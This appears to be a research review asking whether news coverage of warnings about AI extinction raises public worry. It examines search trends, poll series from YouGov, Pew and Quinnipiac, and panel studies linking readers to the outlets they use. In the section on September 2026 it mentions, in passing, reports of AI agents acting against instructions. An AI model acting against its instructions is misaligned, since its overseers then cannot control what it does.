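Rafe and Das chose between versions of their model by how well each predicted 2022, then tested the best one on 2023. This resembles a Granger test but is stricter in one respect, because the model must predict months outside the data used to fit it. The selected version had links from patents to searches but not the reverse. Adding links from searches to patents made its predictions of patent counts worse. This is unsurprising, because the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing,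 so a burst of searches can hardly change how many it publishes the following month.

The link from patents to searches is weaker than it first appears. The model allowed one link for each of the eight areas but capped the number in use at half, and it used exactly four in every check. The links also stayed one-way when Rafe and Das changed the random starting point, the definition of an AI patent and the years covered, but they had switched the reverse links off in all these checks. A better test is how much patents help to predict searches in 2023:

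| Model | Typical error in predicting the search index |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.295 |
| Without the links from patents to searches | 0.295 |
| Without patent counts in the search forecast | 0.316 |
| Last month's searches only | 0.320 |

Removing the links made no difference, because a separate part of the model produces the search forecasts. That part uses last month's searches, the time of year and a summary of patent counts over the previous two months. Leaving out the patent counts increased the error by about 0.02, but the 95% interval ran from −0.033 to 0.052, so patents may not have helped. Rafe and Das say the links help more with interpreting the model than with forecasting. With only 12 months to predict, the test could also have missed a moderate effect.

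They then looked for sudden changes at four milestones in 2022: the image generators DALL-E 2 (April) and Stable Diffusion (August), the White House's AI Bill of Rights (October), and ChatGPT (November). For every month of that year, they tested whether separate models for the 12 months before and after fitted better than one model for the whole period. The eight months without milestones served as placebo dates. A placebo month, February, scored highest. DALL-E 2's month came second in their table, although they write that no milestone reached the top three, and ChatGPT's came 11th of 12. The average scores were almost the same, at −2.09 for the milestones and −2.26 for the placebo months.

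The bad score for ChatGPT's month doesn't show that ChatGPT had no effect on searches, because the score combines predictions of searches and patents, and the patent predictions caused the bad score. ChatGPT also came out on November 30, so in monthly data its effect would start in December, which Rafe and Das counted as a placebo month. For searches alone, splitting the data in December improved the predictions by 0.038, the second-largest gain of the year, behind January's 0.039. January is also a poor placebo, because the 12 months after it include ChatGPT's first weeks. The analysis can't separate ChatGPT's effect from ordinary variation, but a real effect could easily have produced the same result.

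Rafe and Das checked that their index reflects public attention by comparing it with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but only three surveys were available. With three points, two unrelated series would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 61% of the time. Also, Pew's question measures awareness rather than worry.

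Hardly anyone reads patents, so any effect they have on searches would have to come through products or the news. To test agenda-setting, a researcher would need to add a series for news coverage and check whether it improved the predictions further.

### Data for a direct test

*GenAI Governance Framing in Online News (GDELT 2.0, 2022–2026)*, by Couaran, Pathania and Nair (2026), provides data on 1.1 million articles about generative AI from November 2022 to June 2026. The data span about 190 weeks, enough for a Granger test, but a researcher would first have to pick out the articles about catastrophe.

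The search data are a bigger problem, because "AI extinction" had so few searches in most weeks that one or two peaks would largely determine the result. The largest peak followed a statement published on Tuesday 30 May 2023. Google's weekly figures run from Sunday to Saturday, so if coverage came a day or two before the searches, both would fall in the same week and a weekly test would miss the lead. A researcher would need daily figures and more events of this kind.

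*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a later case, a wave of social media posts in which AI insiders warned of human extinction. One parent, Molly Kinder, read them on the walk home from her children's school. If many people came across the warnings this way and searched right away, searches would have risen before newspapers reported on the reaction. A Granger test that counted only news articles would then suggest that the public had led the press, when both had followed the same posts.

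## Did polled worry about AI rise after waves of warnings in the news?

Polled worry about AI rose in 2023, but the polls can't show that the warnings caused it, because ChatGPT spread in the same months. A British pollster and an American one had both asked about AI before that spring, and both found a jump in worry afterwards. Since then, Americans' worry about extinction from AI has fallen and recovered without closely following the known peaks in coverage.

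Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI often enough to show a trend. According to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, most surveys capture opinion at a single moment.

### Britain from 2016 to 2023

The polling company YouGov (2023) has repeatedly asked Britons to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, chance would rarely move such small shares by more than 4 points, so the 10-point rise was almost certainly real. No other cause on the list gained over those 15 months, so a general increase in pessimism does not explain the rise.

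But the share of people who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime was no higher than a year earlier, at only about one in ten.

People can choose AI from a list of possible causes of human extinction without thinking extinction is likely. Someone who expects humanity to survive might have chosen nuclear war, climate change and pandemics in 2022, then replaced pandemics with AI in 2023. AI would have become more salient to them as a possible cause, as agenda-setting predicts, although they thought extinction no more likely than before.

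The lifetime question would miss small changes in belief, though. The extra 10% clearly did not all decide that AI would end humanity in their lifetime, because the share expecting extinction would then have roughly doubled. But the poll would probably not have shown a change of one person in a hundred, and it would have missed anyone who expects AI to cause extinction in the next century.

YouGov said the jump was no surprise, given the headlines about the Center for AI Safety's statement. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 also launched in the 15 months between the polls, so the two polls can't show how much of the rise came from the warnings. Another poll in early March 2023 would have separated the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings, but it couldn't have separated the effect of GPT-4 from that of the pause letter, which came out two weeks after GPT-4.

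Some attitudes were already changing before ChatGPT. In 2023, 64% of Britons wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points from a year earlier and 37 from 2016. These figures imply that support rose from about 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022, or roughly 3 points a year. The rise over the following year was much faster, but ignoring the earlier trend would mean slightly overestimating the effect of the events of 2023.

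### American worry about extinction since April 2023

YouGov (2023) first asked US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth" on 3 April, five days after the pause letter came out, so the series has no baseline from before the letter. Of the 20,810 adults polled, 46% were concerned. The letter and GPT-4 together might have raised that figure by 16 points if it had been 30% in February, or not at all if it had already been 46%.

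YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the result from late 2024, YouGov (2025) reports those from March and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) reports one from spring 2026.

| Interviews | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Change in points | Change needed to exceed sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | – | – |
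| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | −3 | 2.9 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | −7 | 4.6 |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | +1 | 5.1 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | +6 | 5.2 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | +2 | 5.3 |

The last column allows for weighting. YouGov counts some respondents more heavily than others so that its sample matches the population, which makes the results noisier. In the 2026 poll the weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809. This multiplies the variance by about 1 + 0.809², or 1.65, and the margin of error by the square root of that, or 1.29. The margin grows from 3.0 points to 3.8, which is the figure YouGov reports. If the other polls had similar weights, the change needed between March and June 2025 was:

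*1.96 × 1.29 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 1,132 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 1,112) = 0.052, or 5.2 points*

The fall between late 2023 and late 2024 and the rise in the spring of 2025 both exceed sampling error. The first fall is borderline, and because YouGov rounds its percentages, it could be within sampling error. With five comparisons, a stricter significance threshold of 1% for each would be sensible, and only the 7-point fall meets it. The evidence for a recovery looks stronger over a longer period, because worry rose by 9 points between late 2024 and April 2026, though starting from the lowest poll exaggerates any rise.

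Polled worry about AI was about the same in April 2026 as three years earlier, although AI companies had released much more capable models in that time and many prominent people had repeated their warnings.

The timing gives agenda-setting only limited support. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, yet worry was no higher that November than in April. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 6 points to no change. That makes a large, lasting rise after the statement unlikely, unless something else was lowering worry at the same time. YouGov's series has no poll between those months, so it could have missed a jump in June that faded by November.

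The 2024 drop in polled worry would fit agenda-setting if newspapers were printing fewer stories about extinction by then, but it could equally be explained by people having grown used to chatbots. Nobody seems to have compared this poll series with a count of news stories about AI catastrophe.

Other worries about AI grew alongside the 6-point rise in concern about extinction in the spring of 2025. YouGov found that between March and June, the share of people very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about fewer face-to-face interactions rose from 41% to 46%. If coverage of catastrophe had caused the rise in concern about extinction, that concern should have grown more than worries that have little to do with catastrophe. The comparison is rough because the extinction figure also includes people who were only somewhat concerned.

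The same people gave all these answers, so a June sample that happened to include more critics of AI would have raised every figure at once. Another question, asked in four separate polls, makes that look less likely. The share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40%, then 41%, then 47% in June. It was 46% in April 2026.

The national figures also hide a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from around September 2026, shows that since 2023 concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Launches and warnings were national news, so the amount of coverage alone can't easily explain why concern rose only among liberals. The two groups may read different outlets or follow different politicians. President Trump has dismissed the warnings,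 and Brulle and colleagues found that political leaders strongly influenced how worried Americans were about climate change.

### What happened when YouGov changed the question

Critics complained that the first American poll steered people toward worry. Before asking about extinction, it asked about a pause in AI development and quoted the pause letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity".

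YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people on 7–11 April 2023. It moved the pause question to after the one about extinction. It asked first about the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI among nine possible causes, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. The 10% who gave that answer did not get the question about concern.

The result was the same, with 46% of all respondents very or somewhat concerned. YouGov made all the changes at once, so it is unclear whether they had no effect or whether some raised the figure while others lowered it.

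Support for a pause fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second among people asked the identically worded question. In the second poll, YouGov randomly assigned people to that wording or one of two others. Support was 57% for a version with no arguments and 60% for one that added the critics' case. Each version went to only about 333 people, so the differences between them could be chance, but the 8-point drop with identical wording is too large for that. The questions before it had changed, and another week had passed since the letter came out. If the passage of time explains the drop, some of the letter's effect on opinion faded within days, but the poll can't separate this from the effect of the new question order.

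Naming a danger also seems to increase worry about it. Early in the second poll, before the pollster named any causes, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it and 46% about AI causing it. Anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons should also fear extinction, so many people must have become worried, or said they were, only when the pollster named a cause.

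The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people will factor in how likely they think extinction is, while others will report only how bad it would be. Someone in the second group could answer "very concerned" about a danger they give a one-in-a-million chance. News coverage could therefore raise polled worry by making extinction more vivid, without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

People also give answers that are hard to reconcile. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes a Yahoo and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults that October. Most thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, yet 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since more than half gave the first answer, more than a tenth of respondents must have called both likely. They may have imagined AI that is dangerous without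 being smarter than humans, or may never have considered the two questions together.

### Concern about AI in general

The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned than excited. The question measures concern about AI in general, so someone who dislikes automated phone menus could give the same answer as someone who fears extinction. But unlike YouGov's American series, Pew's has a baseline from before the warnings. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023.

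A 14-point rise in eight months is too large to be chance in Pew surveys of thousands of people. In December 2022, ChatGPT had been out for about two weeks and most Americans had never used it. The period therefore includes its spread, the release of GPT-4 and the warnings of the following spring, and Pew's figures don't show how much each contributed to the rise.

Concern then stayed almost level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported new research in which a similar majority were concerned, mainly about AI replacing jobs.

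Between 2023 and 2024, Pew's measure of general concern about AI fell by 1 point, while YouGov's measure of worry about extinction fell by 7. Warnings of extinction may have had only a temporary effect, while people's own encounters with AI, or everyday news about it, may have kept general concern high. But the two pollsters worded their questions differently and interviewed people at different times of year.

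### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of extinction risks, has tried to avoid prompting people to mention AI by asking them to list any three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. It reports that 7% of respondents did so in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in its latest survey.

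Each survey had about 300 respondents from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Ignoring weighting, the 5-point rise over the winter of 2022–23 is about 2.1 standard errors, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The next rise, of 3 points, could easily be chance. The latest, of 9 points, is about 2.8 standard errors and probably real, at least among people who use Prolific.

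The rise between April 2023 and April 2024 was the smallest of the three. Agenda-setting would predict the largest rise in that period, because it included the extinction statement, the peak in searches and the summit at Bletchley Park. Awareness may build slowly, as people hear an argument many times before it comes to mind unprompted. Or the models released since 2024 may have made AI seem more dangerous.

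The survey's author calls it a rough method, admits that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and trusts the trend more than the 24% figure. One reader objected that people can know the argument about AI and still think three other dangers are more likely. This is a serious problem for a measure of awareness, because someone who had read every warning and rejected them all would count as unaware. The question measures something closer to salience, which makes it more relevant to agenda-setting than its name suggests.

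### The warnings of September 2026

A second large wave of warnings came in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for slower development, and there were reports of AI agents acting against instructions. Several pollsters interviewed Americans about AI that month.

Public First interviewed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 20% who saw a significant risk and 17% who thought it almost certain that it could. About half thought AI leaders who warn of human deaths believe their own warnings, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported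 that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

These polls asked very different questions from a June poll by The Argument, an online magazine, in which 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, so the nearly threefold difference in results doesn't show that worry rose that much over the summer. Public First included people who saw only a moderate risk, and Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. People can agree with Quinnipiac's statement while thinking extinction very unlikely.

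The answer options also affect the results. In YouGov's poll that April, 18% said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54%, which closes about a third of the gap between the two polls.

Only a question asked both before and after the September warnings can show whether they changed opinion. Quinnipiac asked one such question, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected more harm, up 11 points in a year. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 53%. Most of the turn against AI therefore came before the warnings, which did not visibly add to it.

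That is weaker evidence against agenda-setting than it may seem, because a warning about extinction need not change how people view AI in their daily lives. People might fear rogue agents and still use a chatbot for recipes. When Quinnipiac asked about agents directly, 33% said they were more concerned about AI agents harming humanity on their own, and 52% about humans using AI to do harm. If recent news had made rogue agents the most prominent attribute of AI, we might expect the first figure to be higher, but without an earlier result we can't tell whether it rose.

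Other pollsters reported growing worry. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% held this view in a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a research group that polls with the Associated Press. The question was about AI in general, so somebody could answer yes because of worries about jobs, electricity bills or schools.

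A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania may still allow a better comparison. The center interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February and March, and repeated some of the earlier questions. Interviewing the same people again removes much of the sampling error, because a change can't come from a new sample that happens to include more worried people. If people's answers in two waves correlate at 0.7 and about 40% are worried, a change of 2.7 points among 1,241 people would be significant, compared with 5.0 points for two separate samples of that size. If the center interviews the same people again, it will have two measurements from before September, which American polls on extinction lacked in 2023.

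### Why few worried voters call AI a priority

The polls so far measure worry or awareness, while agenda-setting is mainly a claim about how important people consider an issue. The June poll by The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about both extinction and issue importance. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

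About 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. So about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue (2 / 27), compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else (4 / 73). Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but voters who think extinction likely seem hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

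This matters for campaigners who hope coverage will put pressure on politicians. If news stories persuaded another 10% of voters that extinction is likely, and those voters then ranked issues the way voters who already think so do, the share who put AI in their top two issues would rise by only about a fifth of a percentage point.

Part of the gap comes from how pollsters ask about importance. Christopher Wlezien argued in 2005 that the standard "most important problem" question mixes how important people consider an issue with how much of a problem it is at the moment. A voter may care a lot about national defense but not name it in peacetime. The same may be true of AI catastrophe, since it hasn't happened. The Argument asked about issues rather than problems, but Jennings and Wlezien found that this change in wording makes little difference to the answers.

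Wlezien's criticism also applies to changes over time. If the 6% rose to 15% after an accident involving an AI system, voters might care more about AI, or they might care as much as before but think things were getting worse. Only the first would be a change in importance, and news coverage could contribute to either.

Asking about AI on its own has the opposite problem. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% said it was very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. That probably overstates how much voters would sacrifice for AI safety. The 6% may understate it, because someone whose third priority is AI counts the same as someone who never thinks about it.

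Chapman University asks Americans every year what they fear, and AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). Fear of AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh. Marketplace also mentions fears about AI's effects on the environment, work and personal relationships, but not fear of extinction. Chapman collected its data in the spring, so the September warnings can't have caused the rise.

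Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make voters give the issue more weight. Jain compares it with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. An AI crisis would also dominate the news, so even if the issue's importance to voters rose sharply, researchers would struggle, as they did in 2023, to separate the effect of the event from the effect of its coverage.

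## Do people who see more AI news become more worried?

In the most direct test so far, people whose usual news outlets covered ChatGPT heavily learned of it sooner than others, but they did not come to see it more negatively. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) compared Dutch articles about ChatGPT with repeated surveys of the same people during 2023. It examined coverage of ChatGPT in general, not coverage of AI catastrophe.

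### Comparing readers instead of national totals

National polls can't separate the effect of an event from the effect of its coverage. A linkage study addresses this by using the fact that readers of different newspapers see different amounts of coverage of the same event. It estimates each person's exposure by combining what they say they read with what those outlets published.

Suppose in the month of a major AI launch, newspaper A prints 40 articles about AI risk and newspaper B prints 5. The share of readers who are worried rises from 40% to 48% among A's readers and from 40% to 45% among B's. The launch could explain 5 points of the rise in both groups, and A's extra coverage may explain the other 3 points among its readers. A national poll would show one combined rise of between 5 and 8 points.

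Researchers who know only which newspaper people read can easily credit that newspaper with an effect it didn't have. De Vreese, Boukes and colleagues (2017), in *Linking Survey and Media Content Data*, give the example of readers who know a lot about a tax reform that their newspaper never covered. The likely explanation is that well-informed people choose that newspaper.

It also helps to interview the same people several times, which is called a panel survey. If worry rises from 40% to 44% between two separate samples, nobody can tell who changed their mind. A panel might show that 14% of people became worried while 10% stopped worrying. It might also show which newspapers each group read.

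Even a panel can't rule out every other explanation. Newspaper A's readers might work in jobs where AI arrived sooner, and would have become more worried whatever they read. They might also tell B's readers about the articles, which would shrink the difference between the groups and hide part of the effect. And if both newspapers had printed 40 articles, comparing their readers wouldn't show the effect, however much the articles alarmed people.

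### Estimating each person's exposure

Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that 17 Dutch print and online outlets published between January and October 2023. In the first wave of a survey, they asked people how many days in a typical week they used each outlet. They then analyzed four later waves, in which the number of respondents fell from 1,212 in January and February to 750 in September and October.

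They gave each person an exposure score for each wave:

*exposure = log of the sum, over all outlets, of (days per week the person uses the outlet × ChatGPT articles in that outlet)*

The article counts cover the four weeks before each wave's interviews. For example, suppose someone reads a newspaper five days a week and a news site two days a week. In those four weeks, the newspaper prints 12 articles about ChatGPT and the site publishes 30. The sum is:

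*5 × 12 + 2 × 30 = 120*

This person's score is the natural logarithm of 120, or about 4.8. The 120 only ranks this person against others. It isn't a count of articles read, since the two outlets published only 42 between them. The logarithm stops a few very heavy readers from dominating the results and makes each doubling of coverage add 0.69 to the score.

To measure tone, Dubèl and colleagues translated every sentence containing "ChatGPT" into English and had a language model label it negative, neutral or positive. An article's tone was the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones. They then multiplied each outlet's part of the sum by that outlet's average tone. If the newspaper in the example had a tone of −0.2 and the site +0.1, the reader's tone score would be 60 × (−0.2) + 60 × 0.1 = −6, which is slightly negative. In the final test, they entered exposure to negative,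 neutral and positive coverage as separate variables.

### Heavier readers learned of ChatGPT sooner

The share of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% in the first analyzed wave to 88% in the last. The survey itself may have contributed, because anyone asked about ChatGPT in one wave had heard of it by the next. But that would apply equally to heavy and light news readers.

Among people who had not heard of ChatGPT by one survey wave, those with higher exposure scores were more likely to learn of it by the next. For someone average in other respects, Dubèl and colleagues' model predicts a 45% chance of learning of it with exposure one standard deviation below the mean, and a 54% chance with exposure one standard deviation above. The model controls for age, gender, education, television news, social media use, enthusiasm for technology and skill at finding information online.

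This is decent evidence that coverage raises awareness. People reported their reading habits before they reported hearing of ChatGPT, so hearing of it can't have caused the habits. But curious people may both read more news and hear about new technology from friends, and the controls only partly account for this.

The effect is also smaller than the 9-point gap suggests. The score is logarithmic, so the person above the mean has roughly 30 times the exposure of the person below it. If the relationship is causal, doubling the coverage would raise the chance of learning about ChatGPT by only about 2 points.

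### Coverage did not predict changes in people's views

Respondents who had heard of ChatGPT also rated, from 1 to 7, whether it would make society worse or better and how large its effect would be. To test whether coverage changed these views, Dubèl and colleagues included each person's previous answer in the model:

*view now = a + b × view in the previous wave + c × exposure + other influences*

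The previous answer is the lagged outcome, like last week's searches in a Granger test. Suppose one person reads a critical newspaper and gives ChatGPT a 3 in both waves, while another reads an enthusiastic one and gives it a 5 in both. Comparing them within one wave would link the critical newspaper to a view 2 points more negative. But neither person changed their mind, and they may have picked newspapers that suited the views they already had. Controlling for the previous answer removes most of this difference.

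It doesn't remove all of it, because *b* was about 0.65 rather than 1. Two people who were 2 points apart in one wave would be expected to be only 1.3 points apart in the next, and the other 0.7 could appear in the model as an effect of their newspapers. If critical people tend to choose critical newspapers, this would produce a false effect rather than hide a real one.

Dubèl and colleagues found that neither the tone of the coverage nor two measures of how strongly it presented ChatGPT's power predicted people's views. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect of the kind they measured. For each standard deviation of extra exposure to negative coverage, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 points more negative to 0.09 points more positive on the 7-point scale. An effect at the negative end of that range, repeated in every wave, would eventually add up to about a third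 of a point.

### What the study could have missed

Errors in measuring exposure make a real effect look smaller. Dubèl and colleagues asked about reading habits only once, but that is probably a minor problem, since habits are stable. *The Reliability and Temporal Stability of Self-reported Media Exposure* (Scharkow, 2019), a meta-analysis, estimated the stability of adults' media use at 0.91, where 1 would mean that people's ranking never changed. The reliability of their answers was lower, at 0.72, so about 28% of the variation between people's answers was noise. That much noise would shrink an effect of 0.17 points to about 0.12.

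Even a perfect record of which outlets people used wouldn't show which articles they read. Someone who buys a newspaper for the football results gets the same score for exposure to AI news as someone who reads every story about AI in it.

The measures of article content are weaker than the measure of reading. The language model's ratings matched a human coder's fairly well on 100 test sentences, but they covered only the tone toward ChatGPT. Researchers had no established way to measure how large an effect an article predicts ChatGPT will have, so Dubèl and colleagues used two proxies: how far the article's tone departed from neutral, and how many "strong" and "weak" words from a standard dictionary appeared near the chatbot's name. An article could describe a very powerful technology in mild words and score low on both.

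For catastrophe coverage, the larger problem is that the researchers left out articles that didn't mention ChatGPT and, in the rest, scored only sentences containing its name. If an article reported that ChatGPT's maker had signed a statement on AI risk, and the next sentence warned that AI could wipe out humanity, the warning would not affect the article's score. Measurement error also distorts results most when the relevant content is rare, and catastrophe is rare even in news about AI's risks.

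There was also little to learn from the coverage, because its average tone hardly changed during the ten months, and the share of negative sentences fell slightly. Tone could still differ between outlets, but people who read a lot of ChatGPT news tended to see more of every kind, which made it hard to separate the effects of negative and positive stories.

Dubèl and colleagues looked for a "moral panic", a sudden and exaggerated wave of public alarm that scholars often blame on the news. They found no sign of one in the newspapers or the public, so they acknowledge that they couldn't test whether news drives alarm during a panic. Their null result counts against the idea that ordinary, mixed coverage of a chatbot steadily makes readers more hostile, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a week of front-page warnings.

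The lagged outcome also excludes anyone without a previous answer, so the first opinion people gave after hearing of ChatGPT could not count as a change. If coverage matters most when people first form a view, the study would have missed that effect.

### The dip in the spring of 2023

The averages in the appendix of Dubèl and colleagues' article show that views did change during the year:

| Interviews in 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Expected size of effect (7 = large) | Expected effect on society (1 = worse, 7 = better) | Average exposure score |
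|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| March–April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 | 3.50 |
| July–August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 | 4.08 |
| September–October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 | 3.98 |

In March and April, around the time of GPT-4's release and the pause letter, people expected ChatGPT to have a larger and more harmful effect than before. By the summer, the expectation of harm had almost returned to its earlier level, even though the extinction statement had come out in late May. The drop from 3.58 to 3.32 is too large to be sampling error.

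But the two averages describe different groups, because only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered. About 180 of the roughly 790 who answered in March and April had learned of it since the previous wave. They were probably more negative than the rest, because people who have just heard of ChatGPT are less likely to have used it. *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet?* (Azrout, Van Berlo and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of 1,489 Dutch adults, found that having used ChatGPT was the main predictor of a positive view.

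The newcomers would have had to average about 2.4 to cause the whole dip, which seems very low when everyone else averaged about 3.6. Around 90 more newcomers joined in the summer, yet the average rose. So some people who already knew of ChatGPT probably became more negative in the spring, though the published averages can't show how many.

The amount of coverage doesn't easily explain the dip. The average exposure score was lowest in that wave, equivalent to about 30% less exposure than in the wave before. But the score counts only articles published before the interviews began. If interviewing started before 29 March, the score would leave out every report on the pause letter, even though people who answered in April could have read many of them.

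The dip also explains why Dubèl and colleagues report a slight trend toward more positive views even though the average was almost the same at the end as at the start. Their model needs a previous answer, so the first views it predicts are those from March and April. It therefore measures the recovery but not the fall before it.

### Worried people may look for the news

Surveys that interview people only once often find that those who follow AI news are more worried. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,000 US adults in August 2023. About 83% were concerned that AI might spread misinformation during the 2024 election. The odds of concern were 1.28 times as high for each step up a seven-step scale of AI news consumption, from "never" to "several times an hour". One step would raise 83% to about 86%. People who got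 AI news from television had 1.47 times the odds of concern of those who didn't.

People who follow AI news would also be more worried than others if worry led people to the news. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people are worried about AI for reasons unrelated to the news, and 60% of them follow AI news because they are worried, compared with 40% of the other 600. Then 240 of the 480 people who follow AI news are worried (50%), compared with 160 of the 520 who don't (31%), a gap of 19 points.

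People who already worry about AI may follow more news about it, and a larger sample doesn't reduce this self-selection. Controlling for age and education, as Yan and colleagues did, helps only if those traits explain why worried people follow the news. Television viewers in their sample were older, and the link between television and concern was especially strong among people over 65. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that something other than television may explain the link. In the Dutch panel, people who watched more television news came to see ChatGPT slightly more positively, when the analysis controlled for their earlier views.

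In contrast to Yan and colleagues, Choi, Lee and colleagues found in *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,206 US adults, that people who saw more information about AI in the media supported AI more strongly. The two results are compatible, since someone can welcome AI and still fear fake campaign videos. Self-selection could also produce both results, if enthusiasts and worried people each read more about AI than people who don't care.

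An average can also hide differences between groups. *In AI We Trust* (2025), based on another US survey, reports that the link between people's media diets and their trust in those who manage AI differs significantly between liberals and conservatives. If the same stories made one group more worried and the other less worried, a study that pooled the two groups could find no effect.

### News, films and more advanced AI

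Most warnings of AI catastrophe concern artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, but few researchers have asked about it. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical ones.

In *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how exposure to AI in news and entertainment is associated with people's estimates of how AI will develop. They drew on cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to a medium moves people's beliefs toward the world it portrays. The theory separates what people believe is true from how they feel about it, so news could change when people expect advanced AI to arrive without making them more afraid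 of it.

But an association between news and these estimates could also arise because people's expectations affect what they read and watch. Someone who already expects such AI within five years has good reason to read about it, and may enjoy films about it too. To find out which came first, a researcher would need to interview each person at least twice, or run an experiment that randomly assigns who sees the news.

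In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, before ChatGPT's release, and interviewed 1,205 of them again that autumn. In the first round, they asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Only 56 people, about 3%, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. People who often followed technology news were more likely than others to mention dangers of some kind, but also more likely to mention benefits.

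By the autumn, respondents who followed technology news almost every day had become more supportive of AI than those who seldom did, by about 0.3 points on a 5-point scale. Watching science fiction made no difference overall. Brewer and colleagues attribute the effect of technology news to mostly favorable coverage of AI. Of the AI stories they sampled, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger out of control. The effect is hard to reconcile with Mazur's hypothesis that even balanced coverage increases opposition.

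However, the researchers didn't match people to the outlets they used, so they couldn't check whether attitudes changed more among those who saw more favorable stories. People who follow technology news by choice may also have been warming to AI for other reasons, such as using it at work. Controlling for their attitudes in March would not account for a change already under way.

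## What happens when people are shown warnings of AI catastrophe in experiments?

People who read or watch a warning of AI catastrophe in an experiment usually rate the danger higher a few minutes later. When researchers assign the warnings at random, the result is better evidence that warnings raise worry than a correlation between reading habits and worry, because worried people can't seek the warnings out. But some of the best-known studies had no comparison group, and none of them measured worry again after the day of the experiment.

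### Five headlines about catastrophe

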